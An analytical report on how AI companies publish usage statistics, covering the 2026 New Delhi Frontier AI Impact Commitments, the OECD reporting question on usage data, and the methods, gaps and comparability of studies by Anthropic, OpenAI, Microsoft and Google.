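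Since Nicholas wrote that no major AI company had shared meaningful information about overall patterns of use, at least four have done so. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, each based on between 200,000 and a million conversations, and Google has since published one. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the kind of business product that Nicholas left out of his proposal.

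He also found that ChatGPT users could download their conversations but Gemini users could not. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) reports that people have since donated both ChatGPT and Gemini histories through a commercial data provider, so Gemini users evidently now have some way to share them. The OECD's collection shows that Microsoft is no longer the only company to have followed a government-backed commitment with a transparency report. Anthropic's pilot was the first known case of a company sharing usage data with outside researchers, though it did not give them chat logs. Governments obtained their first promise on usage data in New Delhi in February 2026.

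His broader complaint has held up better. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that usage and its effects were still among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from new criteria and a different group of companies, but Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which were scored in both years, each lost at least 14 points.

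Some researchers now want more data than Nicholas asked companies to report. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, says clinicians who study AI's effects on mental health need to follow the same person's conversations over weeks or months. Aggregated statistics can't show how one person changes, so these researchers will still depend on donated records or on much deeper access than Anthropic's pilot allowed.

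## The New Delhi commitments of 2026 on usage data

AI developers made their first joint promise to a government about usage data in February 2026, eighteen months after Nicholas published his proposal, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), discussion over the series had moved from the existential risks of frontier systems to AI's real-world effects. A promise about jobs and adoption suited that agenda better than another set of safety thresholds would have.

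### The announcement and the signatories

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February, then called the companies' leaders onto the stage. The commitments are separate from the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding statement that, by Fortune's count, 88 countries and international organisations adopted two days later.

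Companies made two commitments: to publish findings about how people use AI, and to test their systems in more languages and cultural settings. The OECD later added a checkbox to question 2 of its reporting framework that matches the second commitment. Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) describes four areas of focus, because in its transcript the minister names a "third" and a "fourth" commitment that only repeat parts of the second.

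Sources also disagree about who signed. The longest list, in *The Big Picture* (2026) by the consultancy The Asia Group, has seven international companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian developers (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves out Amazon and Cohere. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names the four Indian developers and calls the rest "global frontier AI firms".

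The longest list of signatories, from The Asia Group, has eleven companies and may be missing one. The minister called twelve people onto the stage, using only their first names. Two of them may have represented the same company, but The Asia Group introduces its list with "including" and names Anthropic twice, so it could easily have omitted a twelfth signatory. Anyone checking in 2027 which companies broke their commitments will first need to confirm who signed. The commitments document itself is the place to check, and it is one of twelve outcomes on the Indian government's official page, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*.

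All seven international companies had signed the White House commitments in 2023. None of the lists includes xAI, Mistral or a Chinese developer, although Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote at the summit. The signatories had commercial reasons to please their host. The week of the summit, Anthropic announced a new office in Bengaluru, and OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of an Indian data centre business.

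### What the companies promised to publish

The news agency PTI reported the wording at length in ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). Under the first commitment, the companies "recognise" that measuring AI's spread through the economy helps with policy on work and education, "will work to enhance" analysis of global adoption, and "will publish" their findings by the next AI summit. Outsiders can check only whether they publish.

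They will publish "statistical insights derived from anonymised, aggregated and taxonomized usage data". The OECD quotes the same phrase in its questionnaire, so PTI's wording is probably accurate.

An insight is a finding, so a company can share one without releasing the underlying dataset. For example, it could announce that coding requests from India had doubled in a year without giving the number in either year. Readers would not know whether requests had risen from ten thousand to twenty thousand or from ten million to twenty million, and a labour ministry would treat those cases very differently.

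The three adjectives mean that a company first removes identifying details from its records, combines many users' records into totals, and sorts them into categories such as tasks or occupations. This rules out publishing the conversations themselves and avoids most of the privacy risk of doing so. A drawback of sorting is that any use without its own category ends up under "other".

The companies did not agree on which categories to use. Take a thousand conversations, in which 150 are from programmers at work, 200 are from students doing programming homework, 100 are from students or teachers working on other subjects, and the rest concern something else. One company might sort them by subject and another by the user's purpose:

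| Category | Sorted by subject | Sorted by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 35% | 15% |
| Education | 10% | 30% |
| Everything else | 55% | 55% |

Both companies would be reporting honestly, but a minister comparing them would wrongly conclude that their customers were very different. (The numbers are invented.) Agents make counting harder, because one instruction can set off hours of work that a chatbot user would have spread over fifty messages. Partnership on AI held an event at the summit on monitoring the impacts of agents, and the first takeaway in its *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* is about standardised monitoring.

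Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes one remedy for the United States. NIST would lead work on common standards for measuring AI use, and an index would combine official surveys with providers' own usage records to track adoption by sector and region. A government could add up different companies' figures if they shared definitions, but the New Delhi signatories did not promise to adopt any.

A company can publish its findings directly or, "where relevant", through contributions to international efforts. The second route could be more useful, because a body that received figures from all the signatories could estimate total use in a country, which no company can do alone. It could also make the promise harder to check. If the body published only combined figures, readers could not tell whether a particular company had sent detailed records or a single percentage. PTI's account doesn't define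 an international effort or explain when contributing to one would be relevant.

Publication must also be consistent with "user privacy commitments". A condition like this is necessary because users were often told, or could reasonably assume, that their chats would stay private. But companies write their own privacy policies, so one that wanted to publish very little could point to a strict policy, even if another company had published similar totals without harming anyone.

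### An economic purpose and a single deadline

India's technology ministry said the first commitment is meant to provide evidence for policy on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’*. PTI wrote that the companies will improve analysis of "global AI adoption for economic purposes", a phrase with two possible meanings. If "for economic purposes" describes the analysis, a company could include every kind of use and examine what it reveals about the economy. If it describes the adoption, only use for work or business counts.

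The narrow reading would exclude a lot of usage, including the personal conversations that make up much of Claude's weekend use. The OECD seems to prefer the broad reading, since it asks about AI adoption "and its economic impacts". Under either reading, a company could publish a long report on occupations and leave out what people ask about their health.

The companies also hope that better measurement will "help advance adoption and opportunity". That is a reasonable goal for a government, but it fits awkwardly with neutral reporting, because a company that sells AI has little reason to publish figures showing that customers in some industry tried its product and stopped using it. Nicholas had worried that usage reports would turn into marketing, and this wording does nothing to discourage that.

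The next summit will take place in Geneva in 2027. Having a deadline is an improvement on the White House commitments, which had none, though several companies missed a similar deadline after the Seoul summit.

A company would meet the commitment by publishing once before the Geneva summit. The companies list "meaningful comparison over time" among the benefits of measurement, but comparison needs at least two sets of figures produced in the same way, and they did not promise a second. If a company published again in 2028 with new categories, an apparent rise in educational use might only mean that it had moved homework from "coding" to education.

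In PTI's account, the companies also did not promise to explain their methods, which Nicholas had wanted them to publish. Readers of a usage report need to know the sample size, which products and countries it covers, and how the company sorted the conversations. The sorting method is especially important when a model does the sorting, because the wording of its instructions can change the results.

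Digital Watch's notes on the ceremony list several matters the speech left open, including the timetable, how companies would collect and share their findings, and who would oversee them. The written commitment set the timetable and let companies choose how to publish but, as PTI reported it, named nobody to check the results.

### Which kinds of use the promise covers

| Information about use | Does the first commitment cover it? |
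|---|---|
| Tasks and occupations | Yes, in effect, since companies are to measure how AI spreads through the economy |
| Sectors, countries and regions | Yes, though a company can choose which ones to report |
| Number of users | Possibly, as a measure of adoption |
| Business customers | Unclear; they fit the economic purpose, but PTI's wording doesn't mention them |
| Openly released models | Unclear, and developers usually have no records of their use |
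| Companionship and emotional support | Not mentioned |
| Use by minors | Not mentioned |
| Attempted misuse and closed accounts | Not mentioned |
| Harm to users | Not mentioned |

The OECD is more explicit than PTI about the first two rows. It asks for insights into "occupations and task by region, sector and country", a phrase that is not in PTI's account of the commitment.

The information in the last four rows would help a government protect people rather than plan for changes in the job market. A company could keep its promise in full without publishing anything about how many teenagers use its chatbot late at night, how many people treat it as a partner, or how often it refuses to help with fraud. The company's statistics could also hide some of this use. For example, if a lonely person practises for a job interview and then talks for three hours about wanting to disappear, the whole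 conversation might be counted as career advice.

Companies have practical reasons to start with economic figures. They can sort requests into tasks without deciding whether anyone was harmed. Judging harm would require a definition of it and often facts about the user that the company doesn't have. Companies may not know users' ages either. These difficulties justify leaving some figures out of a first report, but not others, such as the number of accounts a company has closed, which it already knows.

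Companies that choose to leave out business customers omit a lot of AI use. A bank that builds a model into its own software may account for far more work than thousands of people chatting in a browser, and its contract may restrict what the developer can do with its data. The UK government has tried collecting data from the customers instead. Under its *AI adoption insights agreement* of June 2026, businesses promise to share aggregated data on their adoption of AI with the government's AI Economics Institute. This may include how they are redesigning work around AI and supporting their staff. Employers can see how a job changed after the software was introduced, whereas developers see only the requests. But unlike the New Delhi signatories, who promised to publish, the British businesses promised to share their data with the government.

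Models that people download and run themselves are harder to cover. At the same summit, Cohere's research arm launched models for more than 70 languages, designed to run on local devices. If a nurse with no internet connection uses one of them on a phone, Cohere receives no record of it. Developers could count downloads or survey users, although a download count doesn't show what people did with the model or whether they kept using it. This gap particularly affects the Global South, which the commitments were supposed to serve, because cheap models that work offline are most useful where connections are poor.

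### Question 20 and what a "yes" proves

The Asia Group expected companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the OECD's framework. In March 2026, the OECD was still inviting organisations to test a new version of that framework (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2026). The version it launched in May included the New Delhi commitment as question 20.

The OECD asks whether an organisation publishes statistical insights from anonymised, aggregated usage data to help people understand AI adoption and its economic effects. The organisation must tick yes, no or not applicable. If it ticks yes, it must also provide links or describe the scope of what it publishes, including any contribution to understanding adoption in sectors such as schools or public administration.

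This helps anyone trying to follow the commitment, because a company has to answer publicly under its own name. The OECD recommends the question for model developers, application developers and deployers, so organisations that signed nothing in New Delhi, such as a French start-up, can also answer it publicly.

A "yes" on its own proves little. A company that publishes detailed figures for all its products every quarter could truthfully tick yes, and so could one that put a single chart in a blog post two years ago. A company that sends figures to an international project but publishes nothing itself might also tick yes, because the OECD adds a second question, on contributions to international efforts, and provides only one set of boxes for both. The OECD also leaves the word "taxonomized" out of the question, although the note quoting the commitment includes it, so a company that reported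 only its total number of users might consider a yes justified.

The follow-up helps to separate these cases if the company gives links. The company may instead give a description, which nobody checks. A reader still has to open each link and look for the date, the products covered and the method.

A "no" is also ambiguous, because the OECD asks what an organisation publishes now, while the signatories have until the Geneva summit to publish. A signatory preparing its first report for early 2027 should answer no in 2026, and it would not have broken its promise. After Geneva, a signatory that answered no would be nearly admitting that it had broken its promise, unless it had contributed to an international effort and read the question narrowly. The OECD doesn't ask respondents whether they signed the commitments, so readers have to check the answers against a separate list of signatories,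 which is itself uncertain.

### How people received the commitments

Computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune that it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped the New Delhi commitments would begin a process leading to binding international agreements on safety. He was praising their existence more than their content, which has little to do with the safety rules he wants.

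Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, complained that people had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". Neither of the companies' commitments covers those risks, so his criticism of them is fair. It is too broad for the summit as a whole, at least on child safety, because the Indian government's page of outcomes now includes a separate document on AI and children. However, that document does not extend the companies' promise on usage data. The firms were already agreeing to publish statistics, so a count of minors' conversations would have been a natural request.

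The binding agreements that Russell hopes for seem unlikely soon. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised global oversight of AI in his speech at the summit. Most of the large signatories are American, so an international agreement without the United States would do little to constrain them. Voluntary commitments were probably the most India could have obtained from these companies in February 2026, and several might have refused to sign if India had demanded figures on misuse or mental health.

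The commitment is best defended as a modest first step. Aggregated economic statistics carry little privacy risk, and several companies had already shown that they could produce them. Once a company has built a system that sorts conversations by occupation, adding a category for medical questions or emotional support takes much less work than starting from nothing. A public promise also makes it more awkward for a company to stop publishing when the figures become unflattering, for example if they start to show that AI is replacing junior staff.

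The case depends on somebody asking for the second step. Otherwise, companies could limit their usage reports to comfortable subjects, as many did with their model reports under the White House commitments, and publish ever more detail on productivity and nothing on harm. Governments could use the Geneva summit to ask for common categories, yearly publication and at least one figure on safety. They would be in a stronger position if most signatories had met the first deadline.

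### Publications so far

As of early December 2026, no signatory had missed the deadline, because the Geneva summit had not yet taken place. It is harder to tell which signatories have already met the commitment, because a company doesn't have to label a report as its response, and PTI's wording doesn't exclude figures that the company would have published anyway.

Anthropic's brief on India is the kind of document that should count toward the commitment on usage data. According to the brief, India accounts for 5.8% of all use of Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, second only to the United States, and use within the country remains concentrated. But the figures come from a sample of about a million conversations worldwide that took place in November 2025, three months before the ceremony. The data are from the fourth report in a series that Anthropic had started on its own initiative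 and continued after the ceremony with its June 2026 report.

Microsoft had also started early. Its *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) compares AI adoption around the world and finds that it lags where countries lack electricity, data centres, internet access or digital skills, or where AI works poorly in the local language. This is useful to a development ministry deciding what to build first. Anthropic's brief, by contrast, describes what people do with one product once they have it. Both would seem to satisfy the commitment, which the companies defined loosely.

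OpenAI and Google have also published usage studies, so these four companies may need to do little more than continue publishing to keep the promise. Regular figures from Amazon, Cohere, Meta and the Indian developers by the time of the Geneva summit would be better evidence that the commitment had an effect.

Until then, Question 20 gives a partial way to follow them. Five of the seven international signatories appear to have completed the new questionnaire by the end of November, so each of the five should have a public answer to that question. Amazon and Meta had not completed the questionnaire by then.

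## What companies publish about their users

Before the New Delhi summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were already publishing studies of how people use their chatbots. The studies contain far more detail than the commitment requires, but they rarely deal with harm, and outsiders have found them hard to check.

### The main usage studies

Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025. For the first edition, it took about a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Later editions also cover personal use and coursework. Anthropic (2026) based its March edition on conversations from 5 to 12 February, and in June it switched to sampling conversations every day.

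The June edition covers the Claude chatbot, the agents Cowork and Claude Code, and the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. A model sorts conversations into more than 30 categories based on what Claude produced. Anthropic found that 17% of chat and Cowork conversations produced explanations, 15% produced documents and reports, and 11% produced guidance.

As of mid-November, Anthropic had not updated the Index's online dashboard since 26 June, but it was still publishing narrower studies. One, released on 5 November, examined 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions with Claude and 48.1% of those with Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The scientists Anthropic surveyed said that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered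 more to their results than data analysis did.

OpenAI's main study, from September 2025, covers 1.5 million conversations on consumer accounts. OpenAI's economists wrote it with David Deming of Harvard, and OpenAI summarises it in *How people are using ChatGPT*. About 70% of use was unrelated to work. Roughly three quarters of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing.

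Microsoft has analysed the largest sample, 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot. Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) explain in *It's About Time* that Microsoft's system extracts only a summary of each conversation and works out the topic from that. Health was the most common topic on phones at every hour and in every month, according to *Microsoft's new research on Copilot usage* (2025), a post on an investment professionals' forum. Programming dominated in January, and social topics became more common later in the year as Copilot's users became less technical. According to the software company Panto, Microsoft has since analysed more than 100,000 Copilot chats and found that 49% supported cognitive work such as analysis and problem-solving.

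| Study | Sample | Period | Products | What the categories describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Some of each day's conversations | Spring 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and API | Output, purpose and work task |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | 1.5 million conversations | May 2024 to June 2025 | ChatGPT consumer accounts | Topic, purpose and work activity |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | 37.5 million conversations | January to September 2025 | Consumer Copilot | Topic and intent |

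Google joined them in July 2026 with a study of 15 million conversations from more than 150 countries, according to *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026). Google's study covers the Gemini app, the API and AI Mode in Google Search.

The companies choose what to count, and their choices leave gaps. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent reports by two of the companies don't mention erotic or pornographic content, although people ask chatbots for it.

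### From conversations to percentages

Anthropic has described its method in the most detail. It built a tool called Clio, described in *Clio* (2024), which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Suppose a man asks Claude to help him appeal after his insurer refuses to pay for a knee operation. His conversation could end up in a published percentage like this:

1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations, and his happens to be in it.
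2. Claude reads the conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. To "What task is the user working on?" it might answer "appealing a health insurer's decision". Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
3. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. The man's appeal might join a group with other people's disputes over medical bills. Claude writes a name and a short description for each group.
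4. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model also grades each description for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5.
5. Anthropic publishes the remaining groups with their share of conversations, for example "disputing medical bills and insurance decisions, 0.3%".

For multiple-choice questions, such as whether a conversation is about work, the system skips the grouping and counts the answers. Before outside researchers receive the results, Anthropic's staff also read every group's name and description.

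OpenAI used a similar process for its 2025 study. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* explains that OpenAI removed personal information before a model classified the messages, and that no human read the originals. Researchers could also send approved queries to a secure "clean room", which returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

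### Privacy and error

The minimum group size provides much of the privacy protection, but it doesn't always hide small groups. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, with published figures of 70% for low frustration and 29% for medium. The system suppresses the figure for high frustration, but anyone can subtract and learn that exactly one person was highly frustrated. This does little harm unless the reader can also work out who that person was.

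The outside specialists who tested the pilot's privacy protections couldn't identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source tool because the group's description repeated some of the tool's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies.

Raising the minimum number of conversations a subject needs to be published would protect users better but hide more rare harms. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum, which is 0.02% of a sample of 250,000. If one conversation in 10,000 contained signs of psychosis, that sample would include about 25 such conversations. The system would drop the group or merge it with another, and a public health official reading the results would find no sign of the problem.

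The labels can also be wrong. When Anthropic first tested the tool by hand, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their group. That test covered only what conversations were about, so the 3% figure doesn't apply to judgements about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour, which are harder to make. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but the tool puts each conversation in a single group. If the man with the bad knee also asked for a soup recipe, the recipe might never be counted.

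Grouping the same conversations twice also produces different groups, so a small difference in size between two groups may be due to chance. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and open-ended groups to learn what each category contains.

Descriptions of harm tend to be too severe, partly because Anthropic's instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly. For example, Claude might describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". The method can therefore exaggerate common, minor problems, and it can also leave out rare, serious ones.

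The choice of sampling dates can distort a figure even if every conversation is labelled correctly. In the June edition, conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample from that week would have overstated how often people usually ask Claude about tax, which is a good reason to sample continuously, as Anthropic now does. The change also makes the new figures harder to compare with older ones.

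### Shares of messages, conversations and people

A company can describe the same behaviour with a small percentage or a large one, depending on what it counts. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, OpenAI reported that a little over 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern health care, but one in four of its more than 800 million regular users (about 200 million people) sends at least one such message each week.

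The two figures are consistent. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, or 17.5 billion a week. Five percent of those is 875 million, an average of between four and five health messages a week for each of the 200 million people. A health ministry that saw only the 5% figure might think medical advice was a minor use of ChatGPT.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Its researchers recruited 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share their conversations, and analysed only those by adults.

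| Health as a share of ChatGPT use | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Messages worldwide | OpenAI, via Becker's Hospital Review |
| 10% | Conversations mainly about health | Rutgers University |
| 22% | All conversations about health, including emotional support | Rutgers University |
| 25% | Users who send a health message in a given week | OpenAI, via Becker's Hospital Review |
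| 49% | People with at least one conversation in which health was a main or secondary subject | Rutgers University |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. If a quarter of users ask about health in a given week, far more than half should do so over a year, unless mostly the same people ask every week. OpenAI may also define health more broadly, or its users may differ from the Rutgers panel. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without the definitions and the underlying counts.

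Heavy users cause a similar problem. If 90 of 100 users each have two conversations a week about cooking and the other ten each have 82 about code, coding makes up 82% of conversations, but only 10% of users code. A company that samples conversations at random will mostly learn about those ten users.

Researchers can instead sample by user. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), which uses Microsoft data from 2024, samples a limited number of conversations from each person and excludes anyone with fewer than five. The limit stops a few heavy users from dominating the results. But the five-conversation minimum leaves out people who tried the chatbot once or twice and gave up, and a government interested in adoption would want to know about them.

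### Signs of a mental-health crisis

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of a crisis and what share of messages contain such signs. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people.

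| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Signs of psychosis or mania appear in only one message in 10,000, as OpenAI could emphasize, but a critic could point out that more than half a million people show them each week. The number of people is more useful for planning mental-health services. The figures for different signs can't be added together, because one person may show several. The weekly figures also can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total, because some people will show the same signs week after week.

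In the second row, OpenAI counted users who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, but its message count also included implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Dividing one figure by the other therefore would not give the number of such messages per person.

Small detection errors matter a great deal when what is being measured is rare. The medical reference service epocrates describes a study that used a model to find conversations about mental health in WildChat, the public collection of donated chats. On 370 conversations that people had also labelled, the model found 87% of the relevant ones and correctly rejected 95% of the rest, but about a third of the conversations it flagged were false alarms.

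If a company used a model with the same error rates to look for a sign that 1,500 in every million users show, the model would correctly flag about 1,300 of them. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 998,500 users, or almost 50,000 people, so only about one flag in forty would be correct.

OpenAI's method must be much more selective, since a model that wrongly flagged 5% of people could not have produced an estimate as low as 0.15%. But wrongly flagging even one person in 2,000 would add 400,000 people, a third of the 1.2 million in the second row. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its numbers significantly. The estimates could also be too low, because people in a crisis don't always write about it.

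The figures are best read as a rough indication that the number of people is large. They don't show whether ChatGPT caused, worsened or prevented anyone's crisis. Publishing them was still a considerable disclosure, and the company's voluntary commitments had not required it.

OpenAI had earlier described emotional use as uncommon. Its joint study with the MIT Media Lab found no signs of empathy, affection or support in the vast majority of the ChatGPT conversations assessed. The Rutgers panel suggests that emotional support isn't that rare. It accounted for 20% of conversations about health, which made up 22% of the total, so it was about 4% of all conversations. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because one looked for emotional language and the other for people seeking support, and 4% is still a small minority.

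These figures provide little information about children, because OpenAI gave no breakdown by age and Rutgers reports only on adults. A survey by the research institute RAND found that 19% of people aged 12 to 21 had used AI for advice when experiencing difficult emotions, up from about 13% in early 2025, according to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy. A survey can reach young people who use several chatbots or who gave a false age when they signed up.

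### Reports on misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on the criminals, fraudsters and propagandists they catch. These mostly consist of case studies. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 rule-breaking networks since February 2024.

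The case studies help security teams recognise an attack, but they don't show how common misuse is. Forty networks could be nearly all of those using ChatGPT or a tiny fraction of them. To find out, a company would need the random sampling that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed.

Anthropic came somewhat closer in its pilot with outside researchers, because some groups in the researchers' random samples described people breaking the company's rules. Anthropic shared most of these groups with the researchers and later published them. It removed or edited those that explained how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. The removed or edited groups made up 1.8% to 3.3% of those Anthropic reviewed in each study.

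The affected groups contained between 3% and 4.3% of conversations. These figures do not measure how many conversations involved an attempt to defeat the safeguards, because a group's description tends to reflect its most worrying conversations. Anthropic advises against using the groups to measure how often any harm occurs. The public therefore learned something from the pilot about the kinds of misuse that take place, but not how common they are.

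### Why two companies' figures are hard to compare

OpenAI found that programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while tasks from computing and mathematical occupations make up roughly 30% of Claude's use. Claude probably attracts more programmers, but several other differences affect the comparison.

One difference is that OpenAI counted messages here, while Anthropic counts whole conversations. When people used Claude's chat or Cowork to write a blog post, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Counting messages would make writing blog posts in chat or Cowork look 13 times as common as in Claude Code, even if both produced the same number of posts.

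Researchers also disagree about where one conversation ends and the next begins. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* split long chat histories wherever the topic seemed to change, and got about 395,000 conversations from 1.1 million prompts by 2,626 people. Without the splitting, it would have counted fewer conversations and might have missed topics that people raised only in passing.

*Where can AI be used?* shows that the companies also classify conversations differently, although they all use O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. Anthropic had Claude place each conversation among detailed tasks that its researchers had arranged in three levels. Microsoft used GPT-4o to choose from a few hundred broader activities. OpenAI used GPT-5 mini with the same list as Microsoft, but reported its results in broader categories.

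Companies that use the same list of activities can still get different results. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared their own survey of American workers with data from the three companies. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. That includes Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models chose from the same list. The researchers left out Google because it hadn't published its data on individual tasks.

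Companies could find out how much of the disagreement comes from their methods by running their classifiers on the same public conversations, such as those in WildChat, and publishing the results. If two classifiers produced similar results, differences in the companies' own figures would more likely reflect differences between their users. Anthropic already tests outside researchers' questions on WildChat, so the extra work would be modest.

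### A survey that contradicts the logs

Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked workers for their occupation, showed them the ten most important tasks O*NET lists for it, and asked which of these they did and which they regularly used AI for. The researchers therefore knew which job each activity was part of. A company usually can't tell this from a conversation.

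OpenAI's classifier put more than 15% of chats under "Edit written materials or documents", but O*NET lists that task for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a contract is drafting a legal document, and a scientist who asks it to shorten a paragraph is writing up research. The classifier has only the text that needs editing, so it puts both in the same general category. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the companies' data, compared with 22% in the survey.

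Management work seems to be missing from the logs in the same way. *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) reports that 43% of workers direct an organisation's operations, but that OpenAI's and Microsoft's data contain no use of AI for that task. In Anthropic's own survey of roughly 9,700 Claude users, 23% were managers, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for things other than managing. A manager's request for a clearer email may also look like ordinary writing, even when she is using the email to reorganise a department.

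The survey has weaknesses too. It counts a worker once for each task she uses AI for, whether she does so twice a week or a hundred times a day, so its results would differ from the logs even if both were accurate. Its respondents come from a commercial online panel and may misremember what they do, though the results match government surveys on employment, earnings and working from home. Bick and colleagues are unlikely to be hostile to company data, since one of them, Deming, also worked on OpenAI's study.

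The disagreement matters because economists have used chat logs to estimate which occupations AI affects most. Bick and colleagues think those estimates are probably inaccurate and that company data are better suited to describing basic activities. Writing was the most common activity in both their earlier surveys and OpenAI's data. A labour ministry can therefore learn from the logs that people use AI heavily for writing, but should be cautious about using them to predict which jobs will change.

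Logs also contain no information about people who don't use AI. In the survey, no task had an adoption rate above 70%, so many people were doing the same work without AI.

### What the Transparency Index found

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that the AI industry as a whole has not become more open, although usage studies by a few large companies can give that impression. The 2025 edition added questions about usage data and about how companies monitor their models after release. Several of its researchers had proposed the common form for transparency reports in 2024.

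According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed least about use and its economic effects, training data, and the computing power used in training. Training data and computing power are partly trade secrets, but that is harder to argue for basic statistics on use.

The scores fell into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78 out of 100, and IBM's 95 was the highest in the Index's history. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than those with large consumer products, so the developers with the most information about the public tended to be less open overall.

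Wan and colleagues suspect that the large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. For many of the subjects companies disclose least about, the researchers don't expect market forces to bring improvement.

Companies earn points on the Index for disclosing something, whether or not the disclosure is accurate. The scores also predate Google's usage study and Anthropic's pilot, so a new edition might show the largest companies disclosing more about use. One of the researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and had no further part in the project.

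### How outsiders could check the figures

Donated conversations allow the most direct comparison, because researchers can read them and apply their own definitions. The Rutgers panel is large enough to show differences that companies rarely publish. Mothers, for example, asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did. The researchers also found that users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of conversations about politics and brought in an outside source in 0.36%.

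The AI Observatory covers more companies with far fewer conversations. Guo reports that its team combined seven existing collections, totaling 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. Shayne Longpre, who helped lead the project, told her that "no single company report tells the whole story".

Neither project alone can prove a company wrong. If a company reported that 5% of its conversations concerned health and a donated collection showed 10%, the company could reply that people who share their chats differ from those who don't. That would be a fair answer if the company also published its definitions and the age and country of its users, which researchers would need to adjust for the differences and test the reply.

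Anthropic also ran a pilot in which it queried its own data for outside groups. Stanford researchers received results from 249,834 conversations between 25 April and 9 May 2026 for their study, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). The results covered 17 aspects of each conversation, such as how much control the person kept and what went wrong. In nearly three quarters of the conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted.

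In its part of the pilot, METR asked Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, in order to measure how much time coding agents save. To check Claude's judgement, METR compared these estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. Companies could test other labels the same way, such as a user's occupation or level of distress, when the right answers for a set of conversations are already known.

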